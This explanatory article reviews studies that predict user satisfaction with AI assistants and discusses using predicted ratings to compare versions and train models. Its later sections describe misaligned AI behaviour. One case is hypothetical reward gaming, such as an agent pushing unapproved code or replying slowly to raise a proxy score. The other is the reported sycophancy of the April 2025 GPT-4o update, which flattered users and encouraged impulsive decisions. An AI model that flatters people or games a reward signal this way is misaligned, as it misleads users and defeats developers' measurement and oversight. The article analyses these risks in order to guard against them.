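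The researchers then tried the judges on 200 phone calls about booking or changing a flight, most of them with AI agents. Human raters had compared pairs of calls and chosen the one in which the agent handled the task better. Picking the shorter call matched their choice 65% of the time, and no judge did better. Individual raters matched the others 84% of the time. The judges were fairly small open models, so the result is weak evidence about the best models available, but it shows why researchers should compare a judge with a simple rule as well as with guessing.

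### Interpreting behaviour before scoring it

Many search engines now place an AI overview, a summary written by a language model, above the list of results. This makes clicks harder to interpret. If someone opens a result and reads it for more than 30 seconds, the overview may have failed to answer their question, or it may have answered it and made them curious about something related.

Wang and colleagues designed a method called STaRS to deal with this ambiguity. A language model receives the query, the overview and a description of what the user did: how long the overview was on screen, which results the user viewed or clicked, and how the user reworded the query. It also receives the text of the results involved. The model writes what each behaviour suggests about satisfaction and marks the behaviour as positive, negative or neutral. It then weighs these interpretations and gives a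 score from 1 to 5.

In one example, a user searched for "Conference poster layout", had the overview on screen for 42.6 seconds and then searched for "Two-column poster, color scheme". STaRS inferred from the long viewing time that the overview was too wordy, and from the new query that the user had adopted the recommended layout. The user had ticked "Too Verbose" as a reason for the rating. A version with simpler training inferred from the viewing time that the overview was comprehensive, and from the new query that it had not addressed what the user wanted.

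That difference comes from how the researchers trained the model. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out answers and a numerical reward strengthens the better ones. Part of the reward depends on how close the predicted score is to the user's. If the user gave 4 and the model predicted 3, the error is one point out of a maximum of four, so this part is 0.75. But a model can reach the right score through faulty reasoning, so another part rewards it for marking individual behaviours correctly.

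No user had marked individual behaviours, so the researchers had a larger model analyse each training example five times. They discarded analyses that predicted the user's rating incorrectly and took a majority vote on the marks in the remaining analyses. They also ignored any behaviour whose removal changed the larger model's predicted score by less than one point. On test queries, the trained model's interpretations included at least one of the user's stated reasons 50% of the time, compared with 40% when it was trained without the reward for marks.

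Wang and colleagues tested STaRS on two sets of five-point ratings. SearchLog26 contains 6,589 queries from about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine, who answered a pop-up question. They trained on 5,271 queries and tested on 1,318 from other users. UserStudy contains 554 queries by 31 people in a laboratory. UserStudy was too small for reinforcement learning, so they gave the same instructions to a larger language model without training it.

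| Predictor | Correlation, search engine | Correlation, laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| STaRS | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Best conventional model of behaviour | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Best method using only the query and overview | 0.37 | 0.33 |

The conventional models included random forests and gradient boosting, and they also received a score for the quality of the overview as input. STaRS's lead over them on the search data may be slightly overstated, because Wang and colleagues compared different weights for the two parts of the reward on the same 1,318 test queries and don't describe a separate set for choosing them. The chosen weights may therefore have scored best partly by chance.

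A correlation of 0.46 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.22, about the same as the 0.23 that Torres Molina's best program achieved on SUS scores. The STaRS estimate is much more precise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.50 for the correlation.

Withholding only the behaviour from the untrained version of STaRS lowered the correlation from 0.41 to 0.35 on the search data and from 0.41 to 0.29 in the laboratory. Including behaviour therefore raised the share of variance that predictions could account for from 12% to 17% on the search data and from 8% to 16% in the laboratory. This means that some of the variance was unpredictable from the text alone because information was missing, not because of noise. This conclusion doesn't depend on knowing the ratings' reliability.

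### Timing, repetition and cursor movement

Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, predicted satisfaction from how the messages in a conversation relate in meaning and timing. Their method, TRACE, converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then discards the words and keeps only the timing of the messages and the distances between their embeddings. The assistant is probably repeating itself if its replies lie very close together, and the conversation has probably wandered if the messages move steadily away from the user's goal.

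Paid participants held about 2,100 conversations with an assistant, stated their goal for each and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Ratings were lower when the assistant repeated itself and when conversations were longer, with each extra turn lowering the expected rating by about 0.08. For some measures, satisfaction was highest in a middle range. For example, it dropped when the pauses between turns were unusually short or long.

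Gooding and Grefenstette tested their predictors on pairs of conversations that the same user had rated differently. For each of the 76 users, they trained the predictors on the other 75 and checked how often each predictor gave a higher score to the conversation the user had preferred.

| What the predictor used | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Distances and timing | 68.2% |
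| A language model's score for the transcript | 70.0% |
| Both | 80.2% |

The first two methods disagreed on 38.7% of the pairs and made largely different mistakes, which is why combining them helped so much. TRACE did better on creative tasks (74.4% against 67.5%), and the language model did better on accessibility support (75.1% against 70.6%), where users tend to say more explicitly whether they are satisfied.

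From these results, Gooding and Grefenstette argue that relying on text alone "is reaching a fundamental ceiling". They did not compare that ceiling with the reliability of the ratings, because nobody rated the same conversation twice. The 70.0% comes from one language model that read each transcript once and was not trained on these ratings. The researchers acknowledge that a more thorough analysis might do better.

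Their own results suggest that noise does not limit accuracy to 70%. If the combined predictor can put 80.2% of pairs in the right order without predicting measurement error, noise can have reversed only about 20% of them, so at least a third of the language model's mistakes must have another cause. 70% is also not clearly the most that can be predicted from text. TRACE calculates most of its distances from the words of the conversation, so the language model had much of the same information but did not make full use of it. Only the timing and the participants' stated goals were missing from the transcript, and including the goals in the instructions made the language model slightly less accurate.

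Text may reveal even less when questions are about unfamiliar topics. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded cursor and eye movements while 59 online workers read answers from language models. In 695 tasks, the workers saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred. Two language models asked to predict the choice did little better than chance, and programs trained on the text were right about 55% of the time. Adding cursor and eye movements raised this to 64%.

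Cursor movement contributed more than gaze, and a website can record it without a webcam. The cursor was most useful for long answers, probably because people had to move it to the text to scroll. However, Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features from all the data before dividing it for testing, so information about the test cases could influence the predictor. The 64% figure is therefore probably somewhat too high.

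### How noisy would the ratings have to be?

None of the studies with users' own ratings of AI assistants or overviews reports how reliable those ratings are. But the ceiling formula implies that their reliability must be at least the square of the correlation between the predictor and the ratings. A predictor has therefore reached the limit only if the reliability is as low as that square.

STaRS had a correlation of 0.464 on the search data, and 0.464² is about 0.22. If STaRS had reached the ceiling set by the ratings' reliability, 78% of the variance in those ratings would be noise. The random forest had a correlation of 0.29 on the OpenHands ratings, and 0.29² is about 0.08. If it had reached the ceiling, 92% of the variance would be noise, and developers who rated the same session twice would give ratings that correlated at only about 0.08.

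Ratings that noisy are possible but seem unlikely. Hill and colleagues' film ratings had a retest correlation of 0.83. The ChatGPT users repeated only 68% of their choices between two answers, but even that implies a reliability of about 0.36. Neither figure comes from star ratings of a coding session or an AI overview, so both are only assumptions here.

The table applies Spearman's correction for several such assumptions.

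| Assumed reliability | Highest possible correlation | OpenHands, 0.29 | STaRS in the laboratory, 0.41 | STaRS on search data, 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.92 | impossible | impossible |
| 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

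If the questionnaire's reliability is 0.50 or more, the random forest's correlation with true opinions is at most 0.41, so the model would miss most of what distinguishes satisfied developers from dissatisfied ones. STaRS is harder to judge, because a corrected correlation of 0.77 would make it a fairly good measure of opinion, while 0.51 would leave about three quarters of the differences in opinion unexplained.

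Whether noise or missing information is the bigger problem also depends on the reliability. Noise (1 − reliability) and missing information (reliability − r²) are equal when the reliability is (1 + r²)/2, which is 0.54 for the random forest and 0.61 for STaRS on the search data. A retest reliability well below these values would be a reason to collect more ratings of each session, and one well above them would be a reason to look for better signals.

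The calculation assumes that the rating's error is unrelated to the trace, which is doubtful when the trace contains the user's own words. A bad mood that lowered the rating would also affect user sentiment, one of the random forest's two most important features. The minimum reliabilities of 0.08 and 0.22 would then apply only if mood counts as part of the user's opinion, and a retest a week later could show a lower reliability.

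Without measured reliabilities, the correlations also can't show that STaRS is a better predictor than the random forest in PULSE. The difference between 0.46 and 0.29 could arise even if both predictors tracked users' true opinions equally well. For example, if both had a correlation of 0.60 with true opinions, reliabilities of 0.60 for the search ratings and 0.23 for the coding ratings would produce these results.

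## Using predicted ratings to compare versions and train models

A company testing a new version of its assistant needs to know whether the average rating went up, not how each user felt, so a predictor too weak to judge one session may still be useful. Training the assistant to earn higher predicted ratings is riskier, because it changes the behaviour the predictor learned from.

### The reliability of an average

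One user's score tells a company little about a product, because users disagree. Suppose the true average SUS scores of different products have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the scores people give any one product have a standard deviation of 15. For an average over n users,

reliability of the average = between-product variance / (between-product variance + within-product variance / n)

With one user per product, the reliability is 100/(100 + 225), or 0.31. With twenty, the second variance shrinks to 225/20 = 11.25, and the reliability rises to 100/111.25, or 0.90. If researchers repeated the study with twenty new users per product, the two sets of averages would correlate at about 0.90.

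The error in this formula includes real disagreement between users. Ana's liking for the library's booking site is part of her true score, but in a comparison of booking sites it counts as error, because the site's average depends on which users happened to take part. A better questionnaire therefore makes the average only slightly more reliable. If the scores have a reliability of 0.91 among one product's users, removing all the measurement error would raise the reliability of a twenty-user average from 0.90 to 0.91.

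Versions of one product usually differ less than separate products do. If their true average ratings have a standard deviation of 3 points instead of 10, surveying 20 users per version gives a reliability of 0.44, and reaching 0.90 takes 225. Few companies can collect that many survey answers quickly, so it is tempting to average predictions over thousands of sessions.

### A biased proxy stays biased

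Averaging predicted ratings across sessions removes errors that make some ratings too high and others too low, but not an error that shifts every rating for one version in the same direction.

Suppose a new version of an assistant adds a turn by asking a clarifying question before it starts. A proxy that had learned the link between extra turns and lower ratings in Gooding and Grefenstette's data would score this version 0.08 stars lower, even if users welcomed the question. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3 stars, the standard error of the difference is 0.042 stars with 100 sessions per version and 0.0042 with 10,000, so the larger sample makes the false difference look certain.

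Figures from Chen and colleagues show how this could happen with a real product. Users gave their coding agent lower ratings when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 than when it ran on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. But the automatic labels recorded unfinished work in 35% of GPT-5's rated sessions, against 46% of Claude's, and misunderstood requests in 18%, against 28%. The labels were based on users' messages, and GPT-5's users sent fewer of them (13.5 per session, against 19.2), so the labelling model had fewer complaints to find. A proxy built only from those labels would probably have favoured the version that users liked less.

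The number of messages is also an unreliable signal. In another of their tests, the agent showed some users a list of the steps it planned to take. Those users sent 13.2 messages per session, compared with 19.2 without the list, and gave higher ratings. (The paper's text describes an increase in messages, but its table shows this drop.) Two changes to the agent reduced messages by about the same amount but moved ratings in opposite directions.

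### Prediction-powered inference

A company can correct this kind of bias if it has some real ratings for each version. Prediction-powered inference does this while still using the unrated sessions. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced the method and compared it with treating predictions as real data. In every application tested, the confidence interval from uncorrected predictions missed the true value.

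Suppose an assistant has 100 rated sessions and 2,000 unrated ones:

1. Average the real ratings. Say the result is 4.10 stars.
2. Average the predictions for the same 100 sessions. Say this gives 4.00.
3. Average the predictions for the 2,000 unrated sessions. Say this gives 3.80.
4. The rated sessions look 0.20 stars better than the unrated ones, so the sample was probably a little lucky. Move the 4.10 down by some fraction of 0.20.

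In symbols, the estimate is

average rating + λ × (average prediction, unrated − average prediction, rated)

where λ (lambda) is the fraction. If every prediction were a full star too low, both averages in the bracket would fall by one star and the estimate would stay the same. A company comparing two versions makes the calculation separately for each, so a proxy that undervalues one version's sessions does so on both sides of the bracket.

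The original method always set λ to 1. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, showed how to choose it from the data. With n rated and N unrated sessions, the best value is

λ = cov(rating, prediction) / var(prediction) × N/(n + N)

The first part is how many stars ratings typically rise when the prediction rises by one star. If that is 0.5 in the example, λ is 0.5 × 2,000/2,100 = 0.48, and the estimate is 4.10 − 0.48 × 0.20, or about 4.00.

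Choosing λ well matters when predictions are poor. Suppose an LLM judge's scores have a correlation of 0.23 with users' ratings and vary as much as the ratings do, and there are twenty unrated sessions for each rated one. Compared with using the ratings alone, setting λ to 1 would make the interval about a quarter wider, while the best value, 0.22, would make it slightly narrower.

### How much narrower the interval gets

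The variance of the estimate has one part from the rated sessions and one from the unrated ones:

[var(rating) − 2λ cov(rating, prediction) + λ² var(prediction)] / n + λ² var(prediction) / N

Substituting the best λ and simplifying gives

var(rating) / n × (1 − r² × N/(n + N))

where r is the correlation between predictions and ratings. The variance from ratings alone is var(rating)/n. The width of a confidence interval depends on the square root of the variance, so

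width with predictions / width with ratings alone = √(1 − r² × N/(n + N))

As the number of unrated sessions grows, the last fraction approaches 1 and the ratio falls towards √(1 − r²). Only a better predictor can lower the ratio below that limit. The next table assumes twenty unrated sessions for every rated one.

| Correlation with ratings | Example | Interval narrower by | Same as extra ratings |
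|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | Random forest for the coding agent | 4% | 9% |
| 0.46 | STaRS on search data | 11% | 25% |
| 0.65 | Language model in customer support | 23% | 67% |
| 0.82 | None of the satisfaction predictors above | 40% | 178% |
| 0.95 | Perfect proxy, reliability 0.91 | 63% | 650% |

For a test with 150 ratings per version, using the coding agent's random forest helps about as much as collecting 13 more ratings. That may still be worthwhile if the predictor already exists, but a company could also get 13 ratings by running the test a little longer.

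This method usually produces small gains. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) applied it to 83 questions from two large American surveys, using personal characteristics that a much larger census file also records. When estimating averages, programs trained on survey data gave gains equivalent to about 7 to 12% more respondents, and language models gave less. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises against using a judge if its squared correlation with human raters is below 0.2. STaRS barely meets that threshold, and the random forest, at 0.08, is well below it.

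A weak predictor can do harm when there are very few ratings, because λ is then a rough estimate. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, cite a result that, for bell-shaped data, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). With a correlation of 0.29, the method needs at least 14 ratings to help.

### When the rated sessions aren't typical

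The correction assumes the company has ratings from a random sample of sessions. Suppose satisfied users give 5 stars and dissatisfied users give 2. The old version satisfies 70% of users and the new one 60%, so the true averages are 4.1 and 3.8. With the old version, 5% of each group leave a rating. The new version annoys dissatisfied users so much that half of those who would have rated it close the window instead. Three quarters of its ratings then come from satisfied users, so its average rating is 4.25, compared with 4.1 for the old version, and the worse version appears better.

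If the people who left without giving a rating had, until then, behaved like those who gave one, predictions based on behaviour can't reveal the missing complaints. Song and colleagues tested this problem on house-price data by making expensive houses more likely to have a recorded price. Every method they tried gave biased results, as did using only the recorded prices.

### The PULSE comparisons

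Chen and colleagues used prediction-powered inference in the last step of PULSE to compare versions of the OpenHands coding agent. They assigned each new conversation to a version at random, ran each test for two to three weeks and used 150 ratings per version. Besides the two language-model tests and the visible plan, they tried having the agent summarise old parts of a conversation sooner, which saves about half a cent per step.

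| Change to the agent | Difference in ratings, ratings alone | Difference with predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet | 3.9% (−4.0 to 11.8) | 5.0% (2.0 to 8.1) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet to GPT-5 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) |
| No plan to visible plan | 5.3% (−0.3 to 10.9) | 3.1% (1.4 to 4.9) |
| When the agent summarises | 3.2% (−4.7 to 11.0) | 5.8% (−1.6 to 13.2) |

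The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals. A difference of 5% is about a fifth of a star. With ratings alone, only the drop from Claude 4 to GPT-5 is statistically significant (its interval excludes zero). With predictions added, the improvements from the newer Claude model and the visible plan are also significant. Chen and colleagues report that predictions narrowed the intervals by 39.5% on average.

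The 39.5% reduction is about ten times what the formula gives. With a correlation of 0.29 and twenty unrated sessions per rated one, the interval should shrink by 4%, and unlimited unrated sessions would raise this only to 4.3%. Shrinking the interval by 39.5% would require a correlation of about 0.8.

The paper also gives the reductions for the two other kinds of program, which narrows down the possible causes. The first row of this table comes from the formula, and the others come from the paper.

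| | Logistic regression (r = 0.24) | Gradient boosting (r = 0.27) | Random forest (r = 0.29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from the formula | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 to Claude 4 | 3.6% | 17.6% | 61.5% |
| Claude 4 to GPT-5 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 26.0% |
| Visible plan | 4.2% | 50.9% | 65.0% |
| When the agent summarises | 2.8% | 1.0% | 5.5% |
| Average | 4.0% | 19.0% | 39.5% |

Logistic regression's reductions are close to what the formula predicts in all four tests. The random forest's range from 5.5% to 65%, although its correlation with the ratings is only slightly higher than logistic regression's. A 65% reduction would need a correlation of 0.96, and it exceeds the 63% that a perfect proxy could achieve if star ratings were as reliable as the SUS.

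Chen and colleagues attribute the variation to how well the predictor explains the particular sessions in each test. Some variation is normal, but in 150 sessions a true correlation of 0.29 would rarely come out above 0.43 by chance. The Claude comparison also makes it hard to believe that the forest is much better at some tests than others. The percentages in the paper's table of features match 731 rated sessions with one model and 542 with the other, so that comparison seems to account for most of the 1,747 ratings. If the forest had a correlation of about 0.95 with those, its overall correlation could hardly be as low as 0.29.

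A more likely cause, though this is only an inference, is that the forest was used to predict ratings for the same sessions it was trained on. Chen and colleagues measured its accuracy on held-out sessions, but they don't specify whether they also used held-out predictions in the version comparisons. A random forest can nearly reproduce the ratings in its training data, including their noise, so it would look like an excellent predictor in the calculation. The correction would also stop working. If the predictions for rated sessions match the ratings exactly and λ is 1, the first and last terms of the estimate cancel, leaving only the average prediction for unrated sessions.

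Logistic regression with a few features can't memorise ratings in this way, which would explain why its results look normal. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) reports the same contrast. When researchers scored the same data they had used for training, simple regressions still gave valid intervals, but decision trees did not, and the problem grew as the models became more complex.

Song and colleagues measured the harm from reusing training data in an analysis of house prices. They trained a model built from decision trees on 2,000 houses, then reused 1,000 of them in the analysis. For most of the quantities they estimated, the intervals were about two thirds narrower than with the recorded prices alone, much like the forest's 61.5% and 65%. But the intervals contained the true value only about half the time, when they should have done so 90% of the time. When they kept the two sets of houses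 separate, coverage returned to about 90%, and the intervals were only slightly narrower than without predictions.

This explanation doesn't fully account for the test of when the agent summarises, where the forest's reduction was only 5.5%. Perhaps the training data contained few of that test's sessions. Chen and colleagues could settle this by rerunning the comparisons with the held-out predictions they already produced to measure accuracy. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) explains how to do this properly with cross-validation, which uses every rating for training but never has a program score a session whose rating it was trained on. In the paper's tests, the confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

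If predictions narrow the intervals by only about 4%, the drop from Claude 4 to GPT-5 remains significant, but the other two findings do not. The interval for the newer Claude model would run from about −3% to 13%, and the one for the visible plan from about −2% to 8%. Both changes may still have pleased users, but 150 ratings per version aren't enough to show it.

### Predicted satisfaction as a reward

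The same predictor can help train an assistant. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every answer a model tries out, but users never see most of those answers. A predictor can supply a reward for each one. Gooding and Grefenstette propose TRACE for this purpose. Its reward is the rating that a random forest predicts from a conversation's timing and distances.

There is a good case for rewards of this kind. Many requests, such as help with a story or a difficult letter, have no correct answer to check, and the user is the best available judge of whether the help was useful. Gooding and Grefenstette found that what makes a conversation satisfying depends on the task. Troubleshooting conversations that drifted from the stated goal had lower ratings, but drift mattered little in brainstorming, where the development of the user's own line of thought mattered more. They argue that a single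 standard of helpfulness hides such differences. Because TRACE uses only distances and timings, a company could also calculate the reward without keeping the text of conversations.

Benchmarks are the usual alternative, but their results can differ from users' preferences. Chen and colleagues compared ratings with results on seven benchmarks, each matched to a type of task. GPT-5 beat Claude 4 Sonnet on six of the benchmarks, but users preferred Claude for four of the seven types of task. The preferences for individual task types are rough, since some are based on as few as 35 ratings and could easily be off by 13 percentage points. However, the overall preference for Claude was significant using ratings alone.

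Using a proxy to choose between existing answers is fairly safe. Suppose an assistant drafts several answers and shows the user the one with the highest predicted rating. If ratings rise linearly with predictions, answers that score one standard deviation above average on the proxy get ratings that are, on average, r standard deviations above the mean, where r is the correlation between predictions and ratings. With a correlation of 0.46, ratings still improve, but by a little under half as much as the proxy scores suggest.

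Training can go wrong because it produces behaviour that was absent from the predictor's training data. The OpenHands predictor learned that ratings tend to be higher when the agent uploads code with git push, presumably because users have the agent upload finished code when they like it. An agent trained to raise that predictor's score could learn to upload code nobody had approved. Predicted ratings would then rise, but pushing would no longer indicate satisfaction. Testing the predictor on past sessions would not reveal this problem, because the agent was not rewarded for pushing in those sessions.

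TRACE has similar weak points. In Gooding and Grefenstette's data, ratings were about 0.02 higher for each extra second the assistant took to reply, perhaps because fuller answers take longer to produce. A model trained with TRACE could therefore raise its score by replying slowly. Satisfaction was also highest when a poor first reply led into a steady conversation, so a model might learn to begin badly and then recover. Neither has happened, because Gooding and Grefenstette tested TRACE only on recorded conversations and did not train a model with it. TRACE's success at ranking conversations has therefore been shown only for an assistant that was not trained to raise its score.

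### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A different danger arises when users really do give the higher ratings, as happened with ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

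OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that, among other changes, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users had not rated the new answers the model produced during training, so this reward presumably came from a program that predicted their ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

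OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery among its release checks, and decided to trust the users' response over the testers' impressions. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI changed several things at once and describes its account as an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The company also defends the ratings, noting that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Rewarding approval may cause more of the problem than penalising failure, though OpenAI doesn't draw that distinction.

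None of the methods for improving predictions would have prevented this. Users in the trial rated the new version itself, so the results didn't depend on a predictor trained on older sessions. More ratings would have measured more precisely how much people liked it. A retest might have shown that their approval was consistent, but consistent approval is part of the true score, like Ana's politeness. Prediction-powered inference would have estimated the average approval more efficiently. All of these methods treat the user's rating as the thing to be measured, but someone who enjoys hearing that a rash plan is brilliant may give that response a thumbs-up and be worse off for following the plan.

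OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the update, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and says OpenAI will give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Asking users again after a week or a month would catch some bad advice, because by then they may have acted on it, but users who never discover that the advice was bad will still approve of it. Later ratings are also harder to predict from one conversation, and it is harder to tell which of many conversations influenced them.

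### Checking a model after training

A company that trains on predicted ratings can check whether the predictor still works by collecting new ratings from users of the trained model. The most useful figure is the average difference between the new ratings and the predictions (actual minus predicted), which prediction-powered inference already uses as its correction. If that difference was zero before training and is −0.3 stars afterwards, the predicted ratings have risen 0.3 stars more than the real ones. With 150 new ratings and typical prediction errors of about 1.2 stars, the margin of error would be about ±0.2 stars, small enough to detect a 0.3-star gap.

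To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the correlation from 0.46 to 0.30, a company would need about 450 rated sessions before training and another 450 afterwards. The old predictor may need retraining on the new ratings in any case, and each further round of training can create new ways to raise the predicted rating.

Collecting new ratings can show when the proxy no longer matches users' opinions, but the GPT-4o update passed that kind of test. Detecting flattery requires a measure that doesn't depend on approval, such as whether the assistant changes a correct answer when the user objects, or whether the code it wrote still works a month later. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.
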